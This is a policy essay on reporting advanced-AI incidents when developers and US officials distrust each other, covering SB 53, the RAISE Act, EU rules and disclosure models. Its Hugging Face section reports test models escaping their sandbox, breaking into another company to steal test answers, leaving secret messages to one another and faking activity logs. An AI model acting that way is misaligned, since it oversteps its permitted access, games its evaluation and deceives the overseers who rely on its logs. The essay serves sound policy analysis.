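# AI incident reporting when developers and governments distrust each other politically

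## Incident reporting for advanced AI and the parties who distrust each other

An incident reporting regime is a set of rules and channels through which AI developers, their employees or outsiders report AI system failures to others. Airlines, hospitals and network operators have long worked under similar regimes, but they are new for the most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers, the companies that train those models, to report a narrow class of events to the state, and the European Union's AI Act also imposes a reporting duty. Every such regime depends on senders believing that the recipient will use a report to reduce a danger. In the United States in 2026, many of the people concerned instead expect someone to use it to reward an ally, hurt an opponent or win an argument.

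An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, or escaped or defeated a safeguard meant to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Definitions vary, though. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that the OECD and the EU AI Act count only harm that has happened, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press accounts, also includes "near harm". California's law, SB 53, falls somewhere between. Most of the events on its list involve injury or other harm, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody is harmed.

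Mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does so for AI. This gap matters more where trust is low. A death or a blackout will probably become public whatever the developer does, but an incident in which a model switches off a monitoring system on the company's own servers has no victim to complain, so outsiders learn of it only if someone inside the company chooses to tell them.

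Reporting can be mandatory, where the law requires a particular party to report and penalises failure to do so, or voluntary. Either kind can be confidential, meaning that the recipient can know who sent the report but does not reveal the name to others. The standard example of confidential reporting is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a hybrid for AI, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. It also warned that compulsion has limits. Evidence from vaccine reactions suggests that people often fail to file legally required reports, and reporting seems to work better where reporters share the regulator's interest in the risk or get some legal protection for reporting.

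People want AI incident reports for several purposes, which partly conflict. Reports can warn other developers, since a trick that defeats one language model's safeguards often defeats those of other companies' models too. They also help people learn, because fifty reports may reveal a pattern that nobody could see in one. They support accountability by showing who failed and whether an existing law applies, and they give legislators evidence about which rules are worth having. Accountability requires names, which learning usually doesn't, and a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has good reason to disclose less.

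Raw counts of AI incidents can mislead when used as evidence for policy. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that without mandatory reporting, a count combines how often a system fails per use, how much people use it, and how readily anyone notices and reports a failure. Self-driving cars are a rare case in which these factors can be separated, because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report collisions and also has records of the miles driven. For the same technology, the AI Incident Database held 75 incidents over more than ten years, with an average delay of 170 days before a report. General-purpose models have no agreed measure of use comparable to miles driven. A developer that looks hard for failures and reports them candidly may therefore have a higher total than a careless rival, and its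 opponents can use that total against it.

### One report, from discovery to publication

Suppose that in October of an election year, an engineer at a frontier developer finds that a model working unsupervised on a long coding job disabled the program that records its actions and then finished the job. Nothing broke, and nobody outside the company noticed.

Managers first decide whether to tell anyone. Reporting the incident helps the company's case if it has been lobbying for stricter rules, while staying silent helps if it has been lobbying against them. Lawyers then consider the trigger, the legal test for whether an event must be reported. Whether the event "materially increased" the risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, so a company can interpret the test narrowly in its own favour and a hostile official can interpret it broadly against the company.

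The report also needs a recipient. SB 53 requires developers to report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Other designs would use a federal department, or a custodian that analyses reports but has no power to punish. A company with a choice may prefer an office that answers to politicians it gets on with. The recipient's staff could pass a copy to a prosecutor, a procurement office or a friendly legislator, unless limits on the report's use forbid it. The recipient might ask for a fix, restrict the model or do nothing, and it might treat a company that has criticised the administration more harshly than one whose executives gave the administration money.

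An engineer who thinks the company played down an incident may go to a regulator, a member of Congress or a reporter. Managers can then dismiss the engineer as an activist, and politicians can use the engineer's story to promote their own cause. An auditor has to check the report against the company's logs, and whoever chooses the auditor or decides which companies to audit can use that power for political ends. Finally, the agency that publishes a summary can release it the week before a vote, and a campaign can quote one frightening sentence from it in an advertisement.

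### Who suspects whom

Developers fear selective punishment. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after officials learned of a way round Fable's safeguards, months after the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic objected that the same standard, applied to the whole industry, would halt essentially all new releases (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). The objection implies that officials had held Anthropic to a rule that its rivals did not have to meet. Officials, by contrast, said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking capabilities. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the Trump administration, wrote that weekend that the administration valued Anthropic's technical abilities and thought the matter easy to resolve.

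Officials suspect developers of publicizing danger for their own gain. In October 2025 Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto "czar", accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, for instance through rules that only a large firm can afford to follow. Anthropic openly campaigns for regulation, so the dispute is over whether its fear is sincere. An incident report does little to settle that, because a sincere company and a cynical one could file the same report.

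Governments also suspect developers of withholding information. The California report, requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry in June 2025 and noted that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research. A year later, national security agencies in a Republican administration made a similar complaint. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and Anthropic itself later told them that it had added about 50 more. This damaged the agencies' trust in the company, according to a Washington Post account relayed by Herrera and Nolan.

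A developer that reports a frightening event counters the accusation of concealment but reinforces the accusation of alarmism. Staying quiet has the opposite effect, so no reporting record would satisfy an official who held both views.

Partisan politics adds suspicion about developers' alliances. Before his October statement, Sacks had called Anthropic "woke" and said that "leftists" staffed it, which associates the company with the other party. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, charged in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (29 September 2026) that the industry had spent heavily on Donald Trump's incoming administration from late 2024 and had received policymaking influence in return. The group's complaint is about money in politics generally, and it lists both Anthropic and OpenAI as donors.

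Democratic state officials also face distrust. When Meta set up a political committee for California races in 2025, a spokesperson told Business Insider that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation" and endanger the state's lead in technology. Meta was objecting to the effects of regulation, and it said it would back candidates of both parties. Sacks's charge goes further because he also objected that Anthropic had pressed for state regulation. Someone who accepts that charge could see a state agency that collects incident reports as a partner in Anthropic's strategy.

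### Political money in the 2026 midterms

Developers have made it easier to suspect partisanship. AI money went mainly through two rival networks of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes one network, Leading the Future, as wanting light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and the other, Public First, as wanting stronger safeguards.

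The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $12.5 million each in 2025 alone, according to a filing reported by NOTUS. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the Public First super PACs (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit must not spend its money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026); its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own to the Public First network. Meta built separate committees. It has committed $45 million to a group that fights state AI bills and $65 million to two committees, one for each party, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

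Estimates of AI political money vary because they count different things. Stan, citing a tracker run by the writer Molly White, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a narrower tally of federal filings up to 11 November, counts $36.0 million from groups that favour lighter regulation, $26.8 million from groups that favour stronger regulation, and $2.4 million from the ordinary PACs of AI and technology companies. Campaign Legal Center's total is more than $180 million because it counts what AI firms and their leaders gave, including gifts to groups that do not disclose their donors. Donations can exceed spending; Leading the Future, for example, still had just over $20 million in the bank at the end.

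The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state law that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. When he ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is poor evidence that voters rejected it.

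This spending did not divide neatly along party lines. Both networks have an arm for each party, and their advertisements could carry opposing messages. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA", and another that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The filings show that Leading the Future's two arms spent $1.1 million for McAdams and $748,000 for Gober. In Texas, however, the network had spent only on behalf of Republicans by mid-March (The Texas Tribune, 2026).

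Regulation seems to explain the pattern better than party does, but that may not reassure an official reading a developer's report. A New York official reading one from OpenAI will know that the company's president helped fund the campaign against a co-author of the reporting law. A Republican in Washington reading one from Anthropic will know that the company pays for advocacy of rules that the White House has called a racket for its benefit. The midterms also changed who will read these reports. Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans whom either AI network backed in the closest races lost.

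### Doubting competence and doubting motive

A developer may think that an agency means well and still doubt that its staff can understand a technical report or keep it from hackers. Bommasani and colleagues write that companies can share sensitive commercial information with government at little risk, provided that the government has good information security. They also cite an estimate that puts the federal cybersecurity agency's cost of handling mandatory cyber incident reports in the billions of dollars over ten years.

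Officials can have the same doubt about developers. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, raised 38.3% of the incidents. A company with similar monitors could miss many failures even if it hid none.

Incompetence and hostility in an agency that receives incident reports require different remedies. More staff, secure systems, clear forms and longer deadlines help with incompetence. They do not reduce hostility, and a competent agency that is hostile to a company is worse for that company than an incompetent one. Protecting companies from hostility requires limits on what officials may do with a report, a recipient that cannot punish, or a court that will hear the company's complaint.

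It can be hard to tell why officials reject a developer's account of a failure. During the Fable dispute, Anthropic maintained that the bypass was simple and that users could get the same results from other available models. Officials were not persuaded. According to press accounts, they wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. Their position may have been a technical misjudgement, a pretext, or honest caution about an unusually capable model, and the public evidence does not rule out any of these. The next developer to find a failure will have to decide whether to report it without knowing which to expect.

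## How a company decides whether to report

Suppose the managers in the October example, whose model disabled the program recording its actions, care only about limiting the company's losses. They would compare the cost of reporting with the likely cost of staying silent. The comparison below uses hypothetical numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Let D be the company's ordinary loss when officials learn about an incident, such as lawyers' time, repairs and some bad press. Let q be the chance that someone then uses the report for partisan ends, and let M be the damage from that use, such as a lost government contract. A company that reports can expect to lose D + qM.

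A company that conceals the incident loses nothing unless someone finds out. Let p be the chance of that, and F the penalty for concealment. Discovery brings the ordinary cost and the political risk as well as the penalty, so the expected loss from concealment is p(F + D + qM). The company reports if

D + qM ≤ p(F + D + qM).

Suppose D = 10, M = 200, F = 50 and p = 0.3. If the company sees no risk of partisan use (q = 0), reporting costs 10 and concealment costs 0.3 × 60 = 18, so it reports. If it puts q at 0.1, reporting costs 30 and concealment costs 0.3 × 80 = 24, so it does not report. The decision changes only because the company trusts the officials less.

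Setting the two sides equal gives the tipping point:

q* = [pF/(1 − p) − D]/M ≈ 0.057.

With these numbers, a company that sees even a 6% chance of partisan use won't report, whether or not its fear is justified. For example, when the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, other developers could have raised their estimates of q, whether the department had acted out of caution or hostility.

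### Three ways to restore reporting

Any one of three changes would make the company report again at q = 0.1.

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 24 |
| Raise p from 0.3 to 0.4 | 30 | 32 |
| Raise F from 50 to 75 | 30 | 31.5 |
| Cut q from 0.1 to 0.02 | 14 | 19.2 |

Governments can raise p, the chance that a hidden incident comes out, through measures such as audits or protection for employees who speak up. They can raise F by increasing fines for concealment, but this has a drawback where companies distrust officials, because a hostile official could treat an honest judgement that an event fell outside the trigger as concealment. They can lower q by restricting what officials can do with a report, for instance by granting immunity to companies that report or sending reports to a body that cannot punish.

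Raising p and F makes silence more expensive but does not reduce the risk to a company that reports. The more the company fears partisan use, the larger the penalty F also has to be. If the company thought partisan use had a 50% chance of happening, reporting would cost 110, and F would have to be about 257 to make reporting worthwhile.

The state can also impose smaller fines on companies that report themselves. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which the authorities catch only some offenders. Someone who faces a 30% chance of a fine of 100 should be willing to confess if the fine for confessing is just under 30. This deters offences about as well as before, but the state saves the cost of finding those who confess, and they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger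 one.

In the example, suppose officials could waive all of D for a company that reports. At q = 0.1, the company would then expect to lose 20 by reporting and 24 by concealing, and the tipping point would rise from 0.057 to about 0.129. This improvement is real but limited. Kaplow and Shavell's bargain works partly because the person who confesses knows what the punishment will be. A company that fears partisan use would have the predictable part of its loss reduced but would still face the uncertain part.

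Risk-averse companies will weigh that gamble heavily. At q = 0.1, reporting carries a 10% chance of the political damage and concealment only a 3% chance. Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, studied people who must decide whether to disclose something without knowing what their audience wants. For example, a politician with old tax returns may not know whether voters would prefer a high income, which suggests success, or a low one, which would excuse having paid little tax. They found that if such people are also risk-averse, those with extreme information stay silent and those with middling information disclose.

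A grave AI incident is extreme in this sense. An official who wants stricter rules may welcome the report, while one who thinks that developers exaggerate danger for profit may punish the company for it. Both would react less strongly to a modest incident. If Bond and Zeng's result applies here, companies would tend to withhold the reports that matter most. Their model has no penalty for silence, however, and a legal duty to report might offset the effect.

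### What officials can infer from silence

Silence would offer a company little protection if officials could assume the worst of any company that said nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, worked out when that assumption is justified. For example, someone selling a box that holds up to 100 apples might be allowed to be vague about the number inside, but not to lie. A buyer who hears that there are at least six should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty. Sellers foresee this, so they all state the true number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise found that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

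This reasoning works only if the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examined why managers withhold forecasts and similar news, and showed that the argument fails if investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. Managers with bad news can then keep quiet and pass for managers who have no news.

AI incidents fit Dye's case better than Grossman's. Suppose that one developer in five has a serious incident in a given quarter, and that half of those report it. Out of 100 developers, 10 report, 10 conceal and 80 have nothing to report. An official should therefore estimate about an 11% chance (10 in 90) that a silent developer had an incident, compared with 20% for developers overall. So silence makes a developer look safer than average, even though half of the developers with incidents are hiding them. A developer with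 no incidents can't easily set itself apart from those hiding one, because it would have to prove that nothing happened.

A developer often doesn't know whether an incident has happened. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls unrecorded incidents the "dark figure", a term from criminology. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. At Anthropic, an initial scan caught only three of four incidents, and the company's offline monitoring doesn't cover all of its internal use. Both companies had at least looked for incidents and published what they found. If officials don't know what a developer monitors, they can't infer much from a lack of reports.

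### The incentive not to look

A duty to report known risks gives a company a reason to learn less about them. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) modelled firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes results that are better than customers would otherwise assume and withholds worse ones. Mandatory disclosure makes it publish the bad results too, so the information is worth less to the firm and fewer firms pay for it. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that a disclosure duty could largely defeat its own purpose if it discouraged enough research, and that either rule could be better for society.

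Political fear makes this worse, as the reporting example shows. Suppose the company never noticed the incident, but it still has a 0.3 chance of coming out. If it did come out, the company would pay D + qM but no penalty for concealment. At q = 0, the expected cost of the unnoticed incident is 3, against 10 for one that the company noticed and reported, so ignorance saves it 7. At q = 0.1, the expected cost is 9, against 24 for one that it noticed and hid, so ignorance saves it 15.

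Two of the three changes in the table increase what the company saves by not noticing an incident. With F at 75, the company reports an incident it finds, at a cost of 30, while an unnoticed incident still costs 9, so not noticing one saves 21. With p at 0.4, it saves 18. Cutting q to 0.02 reduces the saving to 9.8. Heavier fines and better detection bring in more reports of the incidents a company has noticed, but also give it more reason to avoid noticing incidents. Reducing the fear of partisan use encourages both noticing and reporting, which is a strong argument for starting there.

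A company also benefits from looking for incidents, because it can fix faults before they hurt anyone and customers pay for reliable products. It will look if these benefits exceed the benefits of not knowing. Few managers would need to decide explicitly not to look, since they could leave the monitoring budget unchanged. Checking everything is expensive, so partial monitoring usually has an innocent explanation, and outsiders would struggle to prove that a company deliberately avoided finding incidents.

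Polinsky and Shavell find that under strict liability, where a company pays for all the harm it causes, it no longer minds revealing a risk because its customers expect compensation. But strict liability would do little to encourage reporting of near misses, which cause no harm to compensate. A legal duty to monitor would address near misses more directly, though officials would have to judge how much monitoring is reasonable without knowing what it costs each company.

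### Reports that officials cannot check

This section has so far assumed that a company either tells the truth or says nothing. But much of an incident report is judgement, such as how close the event came to disaster or how likely it is to recur, and officials often can't verify that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses communication between a sender who faces no direct penalty for lying and a receiver who cannot check the message. It shows that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that the range widens as the two sides' aims diverge.

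In the simplest version of the model, the severity of an incident is a number t between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The company knows t and the officials don't. Officials want a response equal to t, while the company wants a milder one, t − b, where b is the gap between their aims. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted. Officials can usefully tell apart at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the resulting thresholds, with two messages requiring a gap below 1/4, three below 1/12 and four below 1/24. At a gap of 1/4 or more, only one message is possible, and it conveys nothing.

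Officials cannot rely on exact figures because the company would understate them. If officials believed whatever number it gave, a company with an incident of 0.60 would report 0.55, and officials would learn to discount its numbers. Broad categories remain credible because understating by a whole category would produce a weaker response than even the company wants. At b = 0.05, the categories are roughly "minor" up to 0.53, "serious" up to 0.87 and "grave" above that. Officials respond at the middle of each range, 0.27 for minor and 0.70 for serious. A company with an incident at exactly 0.53 would like a response of 0.48, about halfway between those two, so it gains nothing by reporting one category rather than the other.

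The categories are narrowest for the most serious incidents, where the company is reporting against its own interest. The pattern reverses for a company that wants a stronger response than officials do, which is roughly what David Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting. Its reports of trivial events are precise, but everything above 0.47 falls into a single category, so officials would learn least about its worst incidents. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the company's bias, b, but in the disputes of 2026 people disagreed even about the direction of a company's bias.

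Hostility widens the gap between what a company wants and what officials want, since a company that thinks officials are out to get it wants much milder treatment. Even when the gap is small, communication can fail because each side expects it to. If officials ignore reports, companies have no reason to write them carefully, which gives officials good reason to keep ignoring them.

In practice, people may reveal somewhat more than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* confirmed in laboratory experiments that less information gets through as the sender's and receiver's preferences diverge, but senders consistently revealed more than predicted. Lawyers drafting a company's report may be less forthcoming than experimental subjects.

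An unreliable channel can also help. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, showed that a small amount of random error improves the outcome for almost every size of gap between the sender's and receiver's interests. They recount an example from the economist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon delivers a message only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, and this uncertainty can make the sender willing to send it. An intermediary that blurs some details of incident reports might have a similar effect. Logs and test results that officials can check help for a different reason, which is that they leave less of the report to judgement.

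### Rivals, staff and later officials

A company's decision to report also depends on its competitors, who can read its warnings. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) modelled a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability in its own system. A public warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests that the laboratory is ahead, which may prompt a rival to speed up. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose, so they warn less often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced laboratories with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of the others. When laboratories can also report through a confidential channel hidden from the rival, the shares that report either publicly or confidentially rise to 31% and 33%, respectively. These figures depend on values Ding chose and are not estimates of real behaviour, but they suggest that secrecy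 from competitors matters even to a company with no political worries.

The chance of discovery, p, rises with the number of staff who know about an incident. If 18 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of revealing it, p is about 0.3. With 25 people, p is nearly 0.4, which is enough to make the company in the example report. Managers can respond by telling fewer people, which makes the incident harder to investigate.

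A company also deals with officials repeatedly. If they catch it concealing one incident, they will doubt its later reports, which adds to F. A reputation for candour may win customers, which reduces D. If officials treat one report fairly, q can be lower for the next, but those officials may leave office while the report stays on file. A 2% chance of partisan use each year adds up to nearly 10% over five years, well above the tipping point.

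Finally, officials can influence p, q and F. Suppose they investigate a critic of the administration more closely, so that it faces p = 0.4 and q = 0.1. The critic reports, because reporting costs it 30 and concealment would cost 32. Suppose they also tell an ally that they would fine it only 20 for concealment. The ally does not fear partisan use, but reporting would still cost it 10 and concealment only 0.3 × 30 = 9, so it does not report. The official record would then contain the critic's incidents and none of the ally's, and anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that the critic was the more dangerous company.

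## Which events must be reported, and how fast

The comparison of costs above assumed that a company and the officials agree on which events the law covers. They could easily disagree about the October example, in which a model disabled the program recording its actions and nobody was harmed.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. The California text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of event:

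- Someone without authorisation accesses, alters or copies out a frontier model's weights (the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine its outputs), and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get round its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

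Only the deception category, the last on the list, can apply before anyone suffers harm.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models.

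Late amendments to California's SB 53 added a requirement of "death or bodily injury" to the incident categories for weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. As a result, a developer whose model weights were stolen would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt. New York's law also became narrower. Its earlier version covered the theft or escape of weights, the critical failure of technical controls and the unauthorised use of a model, according to National Law Review's summary. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, follows California's definitions more closely (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

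The states differ more on speed. California allows 15 days from when the developer discovers the incident. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Only California's law was in force during 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, as do most provisions of the Illinois law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

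A report can be very short. The states' forms require the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. Developers may amend a report when they learn more, but don't have to.

### European and federal alternatives

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which developers can follow voluntarily to show compliance, sets deadlines according to the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of its model's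 involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

The Code also requires much more information. The first report covers the chain of events, the victims, the evidence of the model's role and the company's response. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

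These deadlines are clearer than the rules on which events must be reported. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. One difficulty is that the Code gives precedence to the AI Act's definitions, and the Act counts only harm that has already happened. A developer could therefore argue that a security breach with no further consequences is not a serious incident, even though the Code sets a five-day deadline for breaches. Companies don't have to report near misses on their own, only as supporting data when they report an incident to which the near misses seem connected.

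Three Republicans and three Democrats in the US Congress are sponsoring the FRONTIER Act (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) uses the states' four categories, but it does not require an injury for incidents involving model weights or loss of control. It keeps nearly the same wording for the deception category. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier federal proposal (*Congress moves at tech pace*). A separate bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would allow seven days and cover a model's attempts to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

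The table applies these rules to four hypothetical events.

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act (July text) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights; no injury | No report | Report | Report within 5 days |
| A model breaks into another company's systems; no injury | Report only if the deception category applies | Report if this is "loss of control", which the bill does not define | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
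| A model disables a monitor inside the company; no harm | Report only if the deception category applies | Same as the states, unless this is "loss of control" | No separate report |
| A user dies after following a chatbot's advice | No report | No report | Report within 10 days |

The second event in the table happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use, announced that an intruder had entered part of its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that its AI-assisted monitoring had flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. From a log of more than 17,000 events, the company concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. It reported the intrusion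 to law enforcement and said it did not know which model the system used.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the models that broke into Hugging Face were its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, with their usual cyber safeguards switched off. They left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident in which another unreleased model got out of its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but did not name the authorities (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

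Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the intrusion five days before OpenAI, the developer, did. Hugging Face had also stopped the intrusion before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

It is unclear when a reporting clock would have started. If OpenAI made the connection only on 21 July, the latest possible date, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 24 July, the Code's five-day deadline on 26 July and California's 15-day deadline on 5 August, all after OpenAI's announcement. But OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. If that activity was already a reportable event, even California's deadline would have passed by mid-June, weeks before Hugging Face noticed anything. Whether the clock starts when a developer "discovers" an incident or when it has reason to believe one has occurred can matter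 more than whether the deadline is three days or 15.

### Did California's definition cover it?

Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the incident could qualify only under the deception category. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) found in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the incident might meet some parts of that category's test, but quite possibly not all of them.

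They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the models might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public in July showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. Better evidence came in late August, when outside reviewers reported that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a very clear case of deceiving a developer's monitoring.

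The incident also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena argue that this exclusion does not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment and apparently never planned for an attack on a real company. KQED took the law to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the statute's wording is narrower than that, and Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better.

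The hardest question is whether the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with limited financial harm and no injuries far less serious than mass casualties. An official could answer that the definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and that these models did both. The law also sets no baseline for measuring the increase. If OpenAI already believed that its models could do this, the incident arguably demonstrated nothing new. A company that had underestimated its models would then have more to report than one that had expected them to be this capable.

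California's officials concluded that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". An office spokesperson told Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is true, but a law could cover a model that breaks into another company without covering every stolen password. Snow spoke before the reviewers published their findings about the faked logs, so the state may have based its conclusion on weaker evidence of deception than is now public.

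State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. Both sides had something at stake, since Wiener was running for Congress and the emergency office answers to Newsom. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Because the law requires reports on so few kinds of incidents, an office that has received no reports can't tell whether every developer is complying or none is.

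Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either, according to Mission Local.

### Proposals to change the scope

According to the commentator Goryachev, OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 and cited its own July incident as the reason. Some people will see this as a company learning from a mistake, but others will be skeptical because OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047.

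SB 53 provides for California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The review doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it can change who must report but not which events they must report, although Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, defended the law as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

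Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants to add language on containing models during testing (Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because it relies on disclosure and incident reporting and avoids rigid technical requirements. This is a good argument against rules on how to build a model, but a weaker one for leaving the list of reportable events as it is, since a report of four short items takes little work to write. A company that distrusts officials has more to fear from what they might do with the report.

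### How a vague trigger behaves under distrust

The cost comparison can show what uncertainty about the trigger does. Let r be the company's estimate of the chance that officials or a court would later decide that the law covered an event. The company risks the penalty for concealment, F, only if they do. The expected loss from silence is therefore p(rF + D + qM), and the company reports only if r is at least

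r* = (1 − p)(D + qM)/(pF).

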